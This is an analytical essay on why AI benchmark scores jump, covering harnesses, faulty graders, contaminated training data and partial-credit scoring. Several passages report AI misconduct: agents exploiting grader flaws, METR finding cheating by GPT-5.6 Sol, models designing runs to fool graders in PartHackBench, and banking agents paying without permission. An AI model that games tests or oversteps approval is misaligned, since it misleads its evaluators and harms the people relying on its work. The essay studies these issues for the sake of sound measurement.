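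The curves themselves are harder to transfer to benchmark charts, because most of these studies plot scores against model size, training computing or loss, while the charts use release dates. A rise that looks sharp on one axis can look slow on the other. On MMLU, the rise that Wei and colleagues describe took place somewhere within a 30- to 50-fold increase in computing. If developers quadrupled the computing for their largest models every year, that increase would take about two and a half to three years. This would be too slow to count as a jump on a chart of yearly progress, unless a developer skipped the intermediate sizes and covered the whole range in one release. New releases also differ in more than size, including in their post-training and harness.

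Repeated runs of an agent also can't show whether its model got a lucky random seed in training, because they only measure how much one finished model's results vary. Finding out would require training the model again from the beginning with a different seed.

Most of the smooth metrics depend on a known answer. For a sum or a multiple-choice question, a researcher can look up the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The biggest difference with an agent's task is that it usually has many correct solutions. GPT-4 Turbo's repair of Requests, for example, passed the tests although it differed from the human programmer's.

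Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable ways to write a certain patch, and an agent produces each of them with a probability of 0.05 percent. It succeeds half the time, but the probability that it writes the human programmer's version is only 0.05 percent. A newer model could succeed more often and still give that version a lower probability, because it is more likely to write another solution. A metric based on that probability would be continuous, but it would fall even though the model had improved.

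Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable solutions would solve this problem, but nobody can list them all for a realistic task. An agent's path also depends on the computer's responses. A single failed command can lead the agent to open a different file, and from then on its run no longer matches the reference.

Researchers could still measure the probability a model assigns to each action in a recorded successful run. This would give a smooth curve, but it would test the model under unusually favourable conditions, because every earlier step is already correct. In a real run, the agent has to continue from its own mistakes, and in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, earlier mistakes made many models less accurate. A model could therefore assign a high probability to every action in the recorded run and still fail when it does the whole task itself.

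## Jumps caused by new training, new harnesses and faulty tests

Scores may jump on any scale if a developer finds a better way to train models or a tester switches to a more helpful harness. Correcting faulty tests also changes scores.

### Reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), general language models took four years to get from 0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. The o3 preview then scored 75.7 percent. Like o1, o3 reasons at length before answering, so it could use much more computation on each puzzle. ARC Prize tested the preview with two amounts of computation on the same 100 hidden puzzles.

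| Setting | Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute | 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% |
| High compute | 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% |

The second run used about 172 times as much computing as the first and scored only 12 points higher. Sampling the same model more often therefore explains little of the gain over GPT-4o. But even the first run produced about three novels' worth of text per puzzle, so the comparison with GPT-4o involves both a change in training and a large change in computing.

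François Chollet, who created the benchmark and wrote the analysis, argued that more computing alone would never have got GPT-4 to these scores. Other entries on the leaderboard make this less clear. ARC Prize lists 43 percent for a system by Ryan Greenblatt and 53.6 percent for one by Jeremy Berman. In both systems, ordinary language models wrote many candidate programs, and a harness kept those that worked on the example grids. Chollet guessed that o3 searches through lines of reasoning in a somewhat similar way, but without an outside harness. If we count systems with such harnesses, the record had already passed 50 percent before o3, which added about 22 points.

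OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much it had helped.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scoring formula

ARC-AGI-3 gives partial credit, so it shows whether a graded score is enough to prevent a jump. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal of each game for itself. Each game has several levels, and later ones are harder. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each completed level earns

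level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²,

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. A level the agent doesn't complete earns nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, reasoning between moves costs nothing, so a model can think for as long as it likes before acting.

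Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels,

game score = (1 × *S*₁ + 2 × *S*₂ + 3 × *S*₃ + 4 × *S*₄ + 5 × *S*₅) / 15,

where *S*₁ to *S*₅ are the level scores. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so great speed on the early levels can't make up for missing the later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Every game is one that at least two of ten people completed, but 100 percent is still a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

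ARC Prize squared the ratio to penalise wasteful play. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25 percent for the level instead of 50. Squaring also makes the score rise faster. For an agent that completes every level and improves only in efficiency, going from 10 to 50 percent without squaring would mean cutting its actions from 10 times the human number to 2 times, a fivefold improvement. With squaring, it only has to cut them from 3.2 times to 1.4 times, a factor of √5, or about 2.2. If efficiency doubles every six months, the rise takes 7 months instead of 14.

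The level weights have a similar effect. An agent that completes two of five levels using twice as many actions as a human scores 5 percent. If it improves to four levels at human efficiency, it scores 67 percent. With equal weights and no squaring, the same improvement would raise its score from 20 to 80 percent, which is also a large rise but does not start from single digits.

An agent must also complete each level before it can try the next, so these games are partly all-or-nothing, like other long tasks. An agent that plays at human efficiency has an expected score of 12 percent if its chance of getting through each level it reaches is 50 percent, and 69 percent if that chance is 90 percent.

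### The 2026 scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent. New models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers two later models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent. Larger jumps followed, to 30.2 percent with Claude Opus 5 and 62.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra.

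These results are a little less comparable than they look because the prompt and the amount of reasoning varied. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a change in the standard prompt, which now explicitly invites the model to write down context for its next turn. The March scores come from the older prompt. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that there was only time to test that model at the "high" reasoning setting. Astra scored 62.7 percent at "max" and 54.8 percent at "high", although the two companies may not mean the same thing by "high".

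There may also have been an intermediate step. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent the previous record but also reports, citing ARC Prize, that Anthropic's Fable-class models reached around 20 percent.

None of this removes the jump, and a more lenient scoring formula wouldn't either. If an agent completed every level with the same efficiency, its score without squaring would be the square root of its official score, so 0.5 percent would become 7 percent. Dropping the level weights as well could raise the March score to at most about 8 percent in five-level games, whichever levels the agent completed. Astra would still score above 50 percent under any plausible pattern of results.

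Partial credit did little to smooth the scores because few attempts were partly successful. On most levels, agents apparently went straight from failure to competent play. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a "binary-like pattern" in which a leading model, once it understands how a game works, generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected agents to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but in one of its test conditions, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

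If we treat the games as equally hard, the item response model from earlier implies that the record rose by roughly 1.1 units of ability a month from March to July and 1.0 from July to September. That average pace is fairly steady, although the record was flat for a period in spring. It is also about three times the pace on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, so a new scale would change the shape of the curve but wouldn't explain the speed.

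### Better reasoning or practice on similar games

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which it says made the model better at exploring and planning in unfamiliar games. The researchers saw it translate games into algebra and write its own equations for reflections, which they hadn't seen a model do before. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. These observations are consistent with better reasoning, but a model might also develop the same habits by practising on many similar games.

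Developers had the opportunity and a reason to provide such practice. Anthropic developed Opus 5 when ARC-AGI-3 and its format were already public. The Decoder notes that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles and rewarded exploration and self-correction, without using any of the test games. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its first two benchmarks, whether deliberately or not. A developer can ask a model to invent new grid puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, and then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the hidden test may contain little that is new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to numbers, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't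 mention ARC. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much that knowledge raised its score.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the hidden games different from the 25 public ones. This protects against memorised solutions, but much less against practice at working out the rules of unfamiliar games, which is the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

The best outside check so far comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre.

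Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the weak result might be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beats Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. He added that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had shown broader but much smaller gains on Witness.

The difference in the size of the gains is weaker evidence than it seems. The same improvement in ability can add very different numbers of points on two benchmarks, as in the item response model, and Opus 4.8 started at 1.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The tie with Fable 5 is stronger evidence. If Fable 5 really scored about 20 percent on ARC-AGI-3, it matched Opus 5 on the private games while Opus 5 was ahead on the well-known ones.

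Opus 5 most likely scored higher because it became better at reasoning in general and improved further on this kind of game. One private benchmark can't show how much each contributed, and Ning's results don't cover the even larger rise to Astra. If practice on similar games contributed, the jump was still real in a narrow sense, because the model did get better at playing them, but that is no reason to expect the same improvement on work that doesn't resemble them.

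### Two scores for one model on the same day

GPT-6 Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from the same hidden games and differ mainly because of what the model could remember. ARC Prize's standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning from one action to the next. When the record gets too long, it also condenses the older parts, which OpenAI calls compaction.

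| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two well-known scores come from the best setting in each column. At the same "high" effort, the gap is larger, at 45 points, and the test with preserved reasoning cost less than half as much. Astra scored nearly 100 percent at every effort setting when its reasoning was preserved. With the standard harness, it had to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes at every turn, and its score depended heavily on the effort setting.

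OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. On the public games, preserved reasoning and compaction raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. News reports compared the 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Opus 5 had played the hidden games, which are harder. The experiment suggests that the standard harness had lowered earlier models' scores. Some of the skill recorded in September probably existed before.

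Comparisons across harnesses can also exaggerate a jump. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. That makes the rise look like 92 points, but 37 of those points come from giving Astra the more helpful harness. On the standard harness, the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 is still very large.

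It is hard to say which harness is fair. The standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but it also tests how well a model writes notes to itself, and the companies' own products don't work this way. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all customers and rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now publishes both results.

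A harness made for particular games may not help with any others. Researchers at Duke University built one after seeing three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 played almost perfectly in a general-purpose harness. This is a vendor's report about its own product, and its score can be compared with the official 30.2 percent only if the games were the same.

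### Tests that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

A faulty grader can also make scores wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist built around two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should pass an attempt only if the agent has completed the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks examined in the paper, seven had problems with the first requirement and seven with the second.

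Some of the errors were large. In the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests, the agent is supposed to refuse requests that are impossible. The grader also accepted an empty reply to these requests, so a program that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated success by 31 percentage points because its random inputs missed many errors in the code. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100 percent without completing any tasks.

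Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults can cause relative errors of up to 100 percent in measured performance. An error that large can still be small in points, as when an agent that should score 2 percent scores 4 percent.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes faults that mostly have the opposite effect, making correct solutions fail. The company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Most often, the tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. In one case, they imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features, as in one task that described a single bug but had tests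 covering three.

OpenAI looked only at tasks that were giving models trouble, so the 59.4 percent amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could solve those honestly, the highest possible honest score would be about 84 percent. The record had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, and this ceiling may explain much of the slowdown.

Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description never asked for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. This kind of questioning shows that a model has seen the material, but not how often that helps it in a normal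 run.

These leaks probably don't explain the jump on SWE-bench in 2024. Older models had probably seen many of the published fixes too, and they still scored below 4 percent.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the final update in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together the 42 percent mentioned earlier. The update affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board but model rankings stayed similar.

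Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on Tier 4. If it failed all the faulty problems, it solved about 61 percent of the sound ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected set. The corrections could therefore explain at most about 23 of the 50 points between the two scores, leaving at least 27 or so with some other cause.

### Which faults can create a jump

A fault can produce a jump only if it affects most of the tasks and its effect changes suddenly. If a share *f* of the tasks rejects every correct answer, the score is (1 − *f*) times what it should be, and repairing those tasks divides it by 1 − *f*. Repairs alone could therefore lift a score from below 10 percent to above 50 percent only if more than 80 percent of the tasks had been faulty. On FrontierMath Tier 4, 38 percent of the tasks were faulty.

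| Fault or change | Effect on the score | Can it create a jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct answers | Lowers all scores and sets a ceiling below 100% | Only if someone repairs them and more than 80% of tasks were faulty |
| Grader accepts empty answers | Gives even a useless agent some points | Rarely, but it can hide a jump by raising the starting score |
| One trick fools the grader on nearly every task | None until an agent finds the trick | Yes |
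| Solutions enter the training data | Raises scores on the leaked tasks | Yes, if a new model learns most of them at once |
| Harness discards information that most tasks need | Keeps scores low | Yes, when a tester changes the harness or a model learns to cope |

As agents become more capable, there is growing concern that they will exploit flaws in graders to pass tests. METR encountered cheating when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. A grader with such a flaw can work well for years, because the flaw has no effect until an agent is good enough to find it.

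### Checks that tell the causes apart

A private twin test can reveal leaked answers. The designer writes a second set of tasks to the same specification, keeps it secret and runs the same models on both sets. FrontierMath has something close to this, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the accessible problems in the lower tiers and 42 percent of the held-back ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the accessible problems and 55 percent of the held-back ones. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, and Tier 4 had only 28 accessible problems and 20 held-back ones. Each set would need about 200 problems for a ten-point gap near the middle of the scale to exceed two standard errors.

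A second, closely matched test set doesn't reveal whether a model was trained on that type of task, because that training helps equally with both sets. Detecting it requires a test of the same skill in a different form, such as Witness. To be convincing, such a test would need many games with unfamiliar rules, as well as results for several generations of models.

To separate the effect of the model from that of the harness, a tester can run the old and new models with both harnesses on the same tasks. The published results for ARC-AGI-3 nearly allow this comparison. Astra has scores for both harnesses on the hidden games, but OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's improved settings on the public ones. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol with preserved reasoning on the hidden games would show how much of Astra's gain remains when both models keep their earlier reasoning. Testers also need to record changes to their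 own software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that scores from before and after February 2026 aren't directly comparable, because Epoch significantly upgraded its harness that month.

To check the grader with less effort, Zhu and colleagues recommend running an automatic solver that should pass every task. A program that does nothing should fail every task. Running both would have exposed the empty replies that passed in τ-bench and some impossible tasks elsewhere. It would not have exposed a test that accepts only the function name used in the reference solution.

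When designers correct a task, they can run older models on the corrected version. If the older models improve as much as the new model, the correction explains the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a small example from before the big update. After fixing a faulty problem statement, Epoch gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it, and Epoch adjusted the scores.

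This only works while the old models remain available. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, the o3 that OpenAI released was a different model from the preview that scored 75.7 percent. Outside researchers therefore can't run that preview on new puzzles to find out how much its training on ARC puzzles helped.

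## Giving credit for unfinished tasks

Under pass/fail scoring, an agent that completes 31 of 32 steps gets the same score as one that does nothing. A designer can tell them apart by giving marks for each part of the task an agent completes. Partial credit did little to smooth the scores on ARC-AGI-3, where agents mostly either failed a level or played it competently. But on long office and programming tasks, agents usually get some of the work done, so partial credit has more to measure.

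### Checkpoints in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) presents a much harder successor to the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original tasks. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read a guide, find the right amounts in receipts and bank records, look up employee details in an older report, react to an email that arrives partway through, ask the user about an inconsistency and submit the form.

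When the agent has finished or used up its 500 steps, a grader compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, which are results the grader can verify. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. For the expense claim, one could be that the submitted form shows the correct total. The agent earns marks for every checkpoint met, and its partial score is the share of the available marks earned. Under pass/fail scoring, it needs every mark to pass.

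The order of the work doesn't matter, since there is often more than one sensible way to do a task. Programs do most of the checking. When a program can't check a result, such as an edited image, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions about it. These answers account for 11.5 percent of all marks.

Each checkpoint can introduce a grading error. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could earn marks for a driving route. To find such errors, the designers had two people complete each task and examined attempts by several leading agents.

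The table shows both scores for the models tested at launch, using each model's best result. The last column gives each model's average mark on the tasks it didn't finish, which can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Pass/fail score | Partial score | Average mark on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
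| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

Partial credit is most informative for models that finish few tasks. Sonnet 4.6 leads Kimi 2.6 by four points under pass/fail scoring and by 19 with partial credit. Among stronger models, partial credit can hide a difference. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 have nearly the same partial-credit score, although Opus 4.7 finished 40 percent more tasks.

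Opus 4.8 also finished far more tasks than its partial score would suggest. If it had an independent 55 percent chance of meeting each checkpoint, it would almost never meet all 27. It finished a fifth of the tasks because its successes were concentrated in some tasks, and it scored much lower on others. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes but none that take longer than 163 minutes, even though partial scores remained high on long tasks.

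Scores have risen since then. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists 34.7 percent pass/fail and 70.2 percent partial for Claude Opus 5, and 42.7 and 79.0 percent for the paper's own agent. These results are only roughly comparable with those at launch, because most of the figures for other models come from the developers' reports, and the new agent attempted only 82 of the tasks, after practising on exercises it had devised with the test tasks as a guide. The pass/fail score may soon exceed 50 percent, but since it started at 20.6, this wouldn't be a jump as defined here. The partial score was above 50 percent at launch, which left less than half of its scale for later gains.

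### Weighted subtasks

A designer can also divide a task into fewer, larger parts and decide how much each is worth. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, do this for 46 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. If subtask *k* has weight *w*ₖ and the agent earns a mark *r*ₖ between 0 and 1 for it, then

task score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ).

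Suppose a task has four subtasks and the agent completes all except the last. If the subtasks have equal weight, the agent scores 75 percent. If the last one counts three times as much as each of the others, it scores 50 percent. An agent can also earn partial credit on a single subtask. For instance, an agent that has to reproduce a published figure gets full marks if its numbers are close enough, and less as the error grows. It can't get more than full marks, even if it does better than the reference.

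OSWorld 2.0 awards marks for a long list of small results. The benchmark described here instead puts most of the weight on hidden test cases that are harder than the visible examples, so an agent can't earn much by handling only the easy cases. Both benchmarks grade the final state.

Seventeen models attempted each task once, for a total of 782 attempts. About 6 percent of attempts earned at least 95 percent of the marks, which Li and colleagues count as a pass, and 31 percent earned almost nothing. The remaining 63 percent were in between, and pass/fail scoring would treat them all as failures. The best model, Grok 4.5, earned 51 percent of the marks on average. It passed 28.3 percent of the tasks, but would have passed only 19.6 percent if a pass required full marks.

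Ten of the 17 models never got full marks on any task, but their average marks at least give some basis for ranking them. With only 46 tasks, though, small differences in the average could easily be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.4 averaged 27 percent and GLM 5.2 averaged 32 percent, and each passed one task.

Li and colleagues expect near-misses to be an early sign of progress. They found 90 near-misses, which earned between 75 and 95 percent of the marks, compared with 50 passes. Their expectation is plausible, but they didn't follow successive models, so their results can't show whether near-misses turn into passes a few months later or stay near-misses for years.

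### What happens to the jump

Suppose a task has 32 steps and the agent stops at its first error. With a reliability of *p* per step, it gets as far as completing the fifth step with probability *p*⁵, so the average share of steps completed is

(*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²) / 32.

| Reliability per step | Pass/fail score | Average share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 93% | 10% | 37% |
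| 98% | 52% | 73% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% |

Partial credit raises scores that would otherwise be near zero and makes them rise more gradually. As the reliability of each step goes from 80 to 98 percent, the average share of steps completed grows about sixfold, while the pass/fail score grows more than 600-fold.

If the failure rate per step halves every seven months, the pass/fail score takes 12 months to rise from 10 to 50 percent, and the share of steps completed takes about 18. The slower rise is less useful than the earlier timing. The share of steps completed reaches 10 percent while fewer than one attempt in 5,000 succeeds, about 13 months before the pass/fail score reaches 10 percent.

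But partial credit doesn't necessarily prevent a jump. If the failure rate halves every four months, the two rises take 7 and 10 months, both fast enough to count as jumps.

The result also depends on how closely the steps are linked. If an agent can carry on after an error and its errors are independent, its average score equals its reliability per step. The first three rows of the table would then be 80, 93 and 98 percent, so scores would start near the maximum. OSWorld 2.0 seems to lie between these extremes, because an agent can miss one checkpoint and still meet others, but one misunderstanding can make it miss many.

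### The UK's simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's computer network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. For each model, it reports both the average number of steps completed and how many attempts reached the end.

| Model | Published | Average steps completed | Attempts that finished |
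|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | not stated | 6 of 10 |

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model raised the best completion rate from 30 to 60 percent about a month later. Each model made ten attempts, so the difference between three and six successes could be due to chance, but the difference between none and six is unlikely to be.

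Pass/fail scoring would have given every model before Mythos Preview a zero. The step counts showed that Opus 4.6 already got halfway on average, completing 16 steps. If all steps were equally hard and the agent stopped at its first error, that average would imply a completion rate of about 22 percent, and ten attempts in a row would still fail about 9 percent of the time. This calculation would have shown that a first success could come at any time. For Mythos Preview, the same calculation gives a completion rate of 46 percent, somewhat higher than the three successes in ten that AISI saw.

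The step counts were therefore a usable warning that completion might be close, but they couldn't be used to predict when it would happen. If every attempt had stopped at the same difficult step, the average could have stayed at 16 for a year, or risen to 32 as soon as a model got past that step. The warning was also short, because Opus 4.6 came out only about two months before Mythos Preview.

A model that gets stuck on one step may still be able to complete the later ones, as results from a second simulated network show. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck on this network and never finished, but AISI noted that it got stuck outside the specialised part that the test was meant to examine. In May, the newer version finished three of ten attempts.

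The number of steps an agent completes also depends on how many tokens it may use. Models were still making progress when they reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so the averages probably understate what they could do with more. On the other hand, the simulated networks have no active defenders, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected company.

### Why half the marks may not mean half the work

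The same number of marks can represent very different amounts of progress. Suppose 31 of a task's 32 steps take a person five minutes each and the last takes a week. An agent that completes only the short steps scores 97 percent for work that would take a person less than three hours. The score on such a task can show plenty of early progress, but it stops rising just before the part that matters.

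Weights can correct this only if the designer knows which parts are hard for an agent. Results from several models are better evidence of that than human working times, because they show where agents stop, but they give no information about steps that no agent has reached yet.

### When almost finished is worth nothing

In some work, a single mistake can make an otherwise good result useless or harmful. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 simulated banking tasks, giving each model eight attempts at each task. In one task, the agent had to credit a business customer for returned goods and charge the processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, it charged the fees twice, usually leaving the customer $344.20 short. The agent had read the records and done most of the sums correctly, but a bank that relied on the result would have to find the error and repay the customer.

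Bank-World gives partial credit for incomplete work, but failing any mandatory requirement reduces the score to zero. For example, on tasks that require approval, all 41 attempts in which the agent paid without permission or paid an amount other than the approved one scored zero. Of all 1,600 attempts, 51 percent scored zero, 41 percent got full marks and only 8 percent scored in between. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the share in between was 63 percent. The two benchmarks differ in tasks and models, but Bank-World's mandatory requirements probably explain much of the gap.

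This rule makes the score a better guide to usable work, but it also brings back much of the all-or-nothing behaviour that partial credit was meant to remove. The designer can still show progress by publishing the results of the individual checks next to the score. In the tasks without a simulated colleague, for example, agents reached an accepted main decision in 574 of 800 attempts but failed to carry out the required actions in 173 of those. A forecaster can learn from these counts that agents' financial judgement is ahead of their ability to complete the work, while a bank deciding whether to use an agent needs the number of full passes.

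### Credit for progress the agent has undone

A grader can also give credit for progress that no longer exists. Suppose a task has four goals, and the agent achieves all four but then undoes two of them. A grader that records the highest number achieved at any time gives 100 percent, although only two goals are still met at the end.

Yang, Xie and Xiong (2026), in *PartHackBench*, measured this error on 18 small synthetic tasks. They had a language model design runs to fool such a grader, then paired each with an honest run that ended with the same goals achieved, so any difference in score came from the grader. In the 15 tasks for which they found valid pairs, the misleading runs scored an average of 0.252 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

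They also took 14 honest runs and added an action that undid some of the progress. The grader that recorded the highest number achieved didn't lower its score for any of them, because a past maximum can't fall. A grader that scored only the final state lowered its score in all 14 cases, and it gave both runs in every pair the same score.

Two language models used as judges did almost as well. They added only about 0.02 to the scores of misleading runs on average, and one detected 10 of the 14 reversals while the other detected 12. When the attacking model designed runs specifically to fool these judges, the average error rose to 0.07 for one and 0.05 for the other.

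The researchers asked a model to look for such errors, so the experiment shows that they are possible but not how often agents cause them in ordinary work. OSWorld 2.0 and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench avoid this problem by grading the final state. But a final-state grader may miss other faults. For example, if an agent makes a payment before it has permission and the permission arrives later, the final account balance looks correct. Bank-World therefore also checks recorded actions.

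### When success is too rare to observe

For some dangerous tasks, even a success rate of 0.1 percent may be too high, and measuring a rate that low directly takes thousands of attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 attempts. The best result on OSWorld 2.0 cost about $72 per attempt, so 3,000 attempts at one task would cost more than $200,000.

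One approach, which *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) calls PassUntil, is to keep sampling until the number of successes reaches a target, *r*, chosen in advance. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. For example, ten successes in 20,000 attempts give an estimate of 0.05 percent. The estimate's typical error is about 1/√*r* of its value, or roughly a third in this example. This relative error stays about the same however rare success is, but rarer success requires more attempts.

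This method may reveal large differences between models that all appear to score zero. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* reports that small models improve consistently with size even where ordinary tests show hardly any progress. The method could be useful for long tasks, where halving the failure rate per step can raise the success rate from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. A tester who could measure the 0.01 percent rate would see a hundredfold improvement before most people noticed any change.

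At a success rate of 0.01 percent, however, it takes about 30,000 attempts to reliably see even one success. That may be possible for short answers that a program can check, but hardly for tasks that take an agent hours. The method also requires that random guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple-choice questions.

### Multiplying milestones

A cheaper method is to measure the parts of a task separately. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing a task into milestones that the agent must reach in order. The tester starts the agent at each milestone with the earlier ones already completed, measures how often it reaches the next, and multiplies these success rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole task.

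Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each 10 percent of the time, so its overall success rate is 0.1 percent. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the tester will see about ten successes at each, whereas 300 attempts at the whole task have a 74 percent chance of producing no success at all. Multiplying the three measured pass rates gives the tester a rough estimate of the overall rate, with a typical error of about half its value.

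In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes solve, so they could compare the estimates with the real success rates. They ran each whole task 100 times and tested each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent had passed every milestone in order, the real rate fell outside the 97.5 percent confidence interval for just one task.

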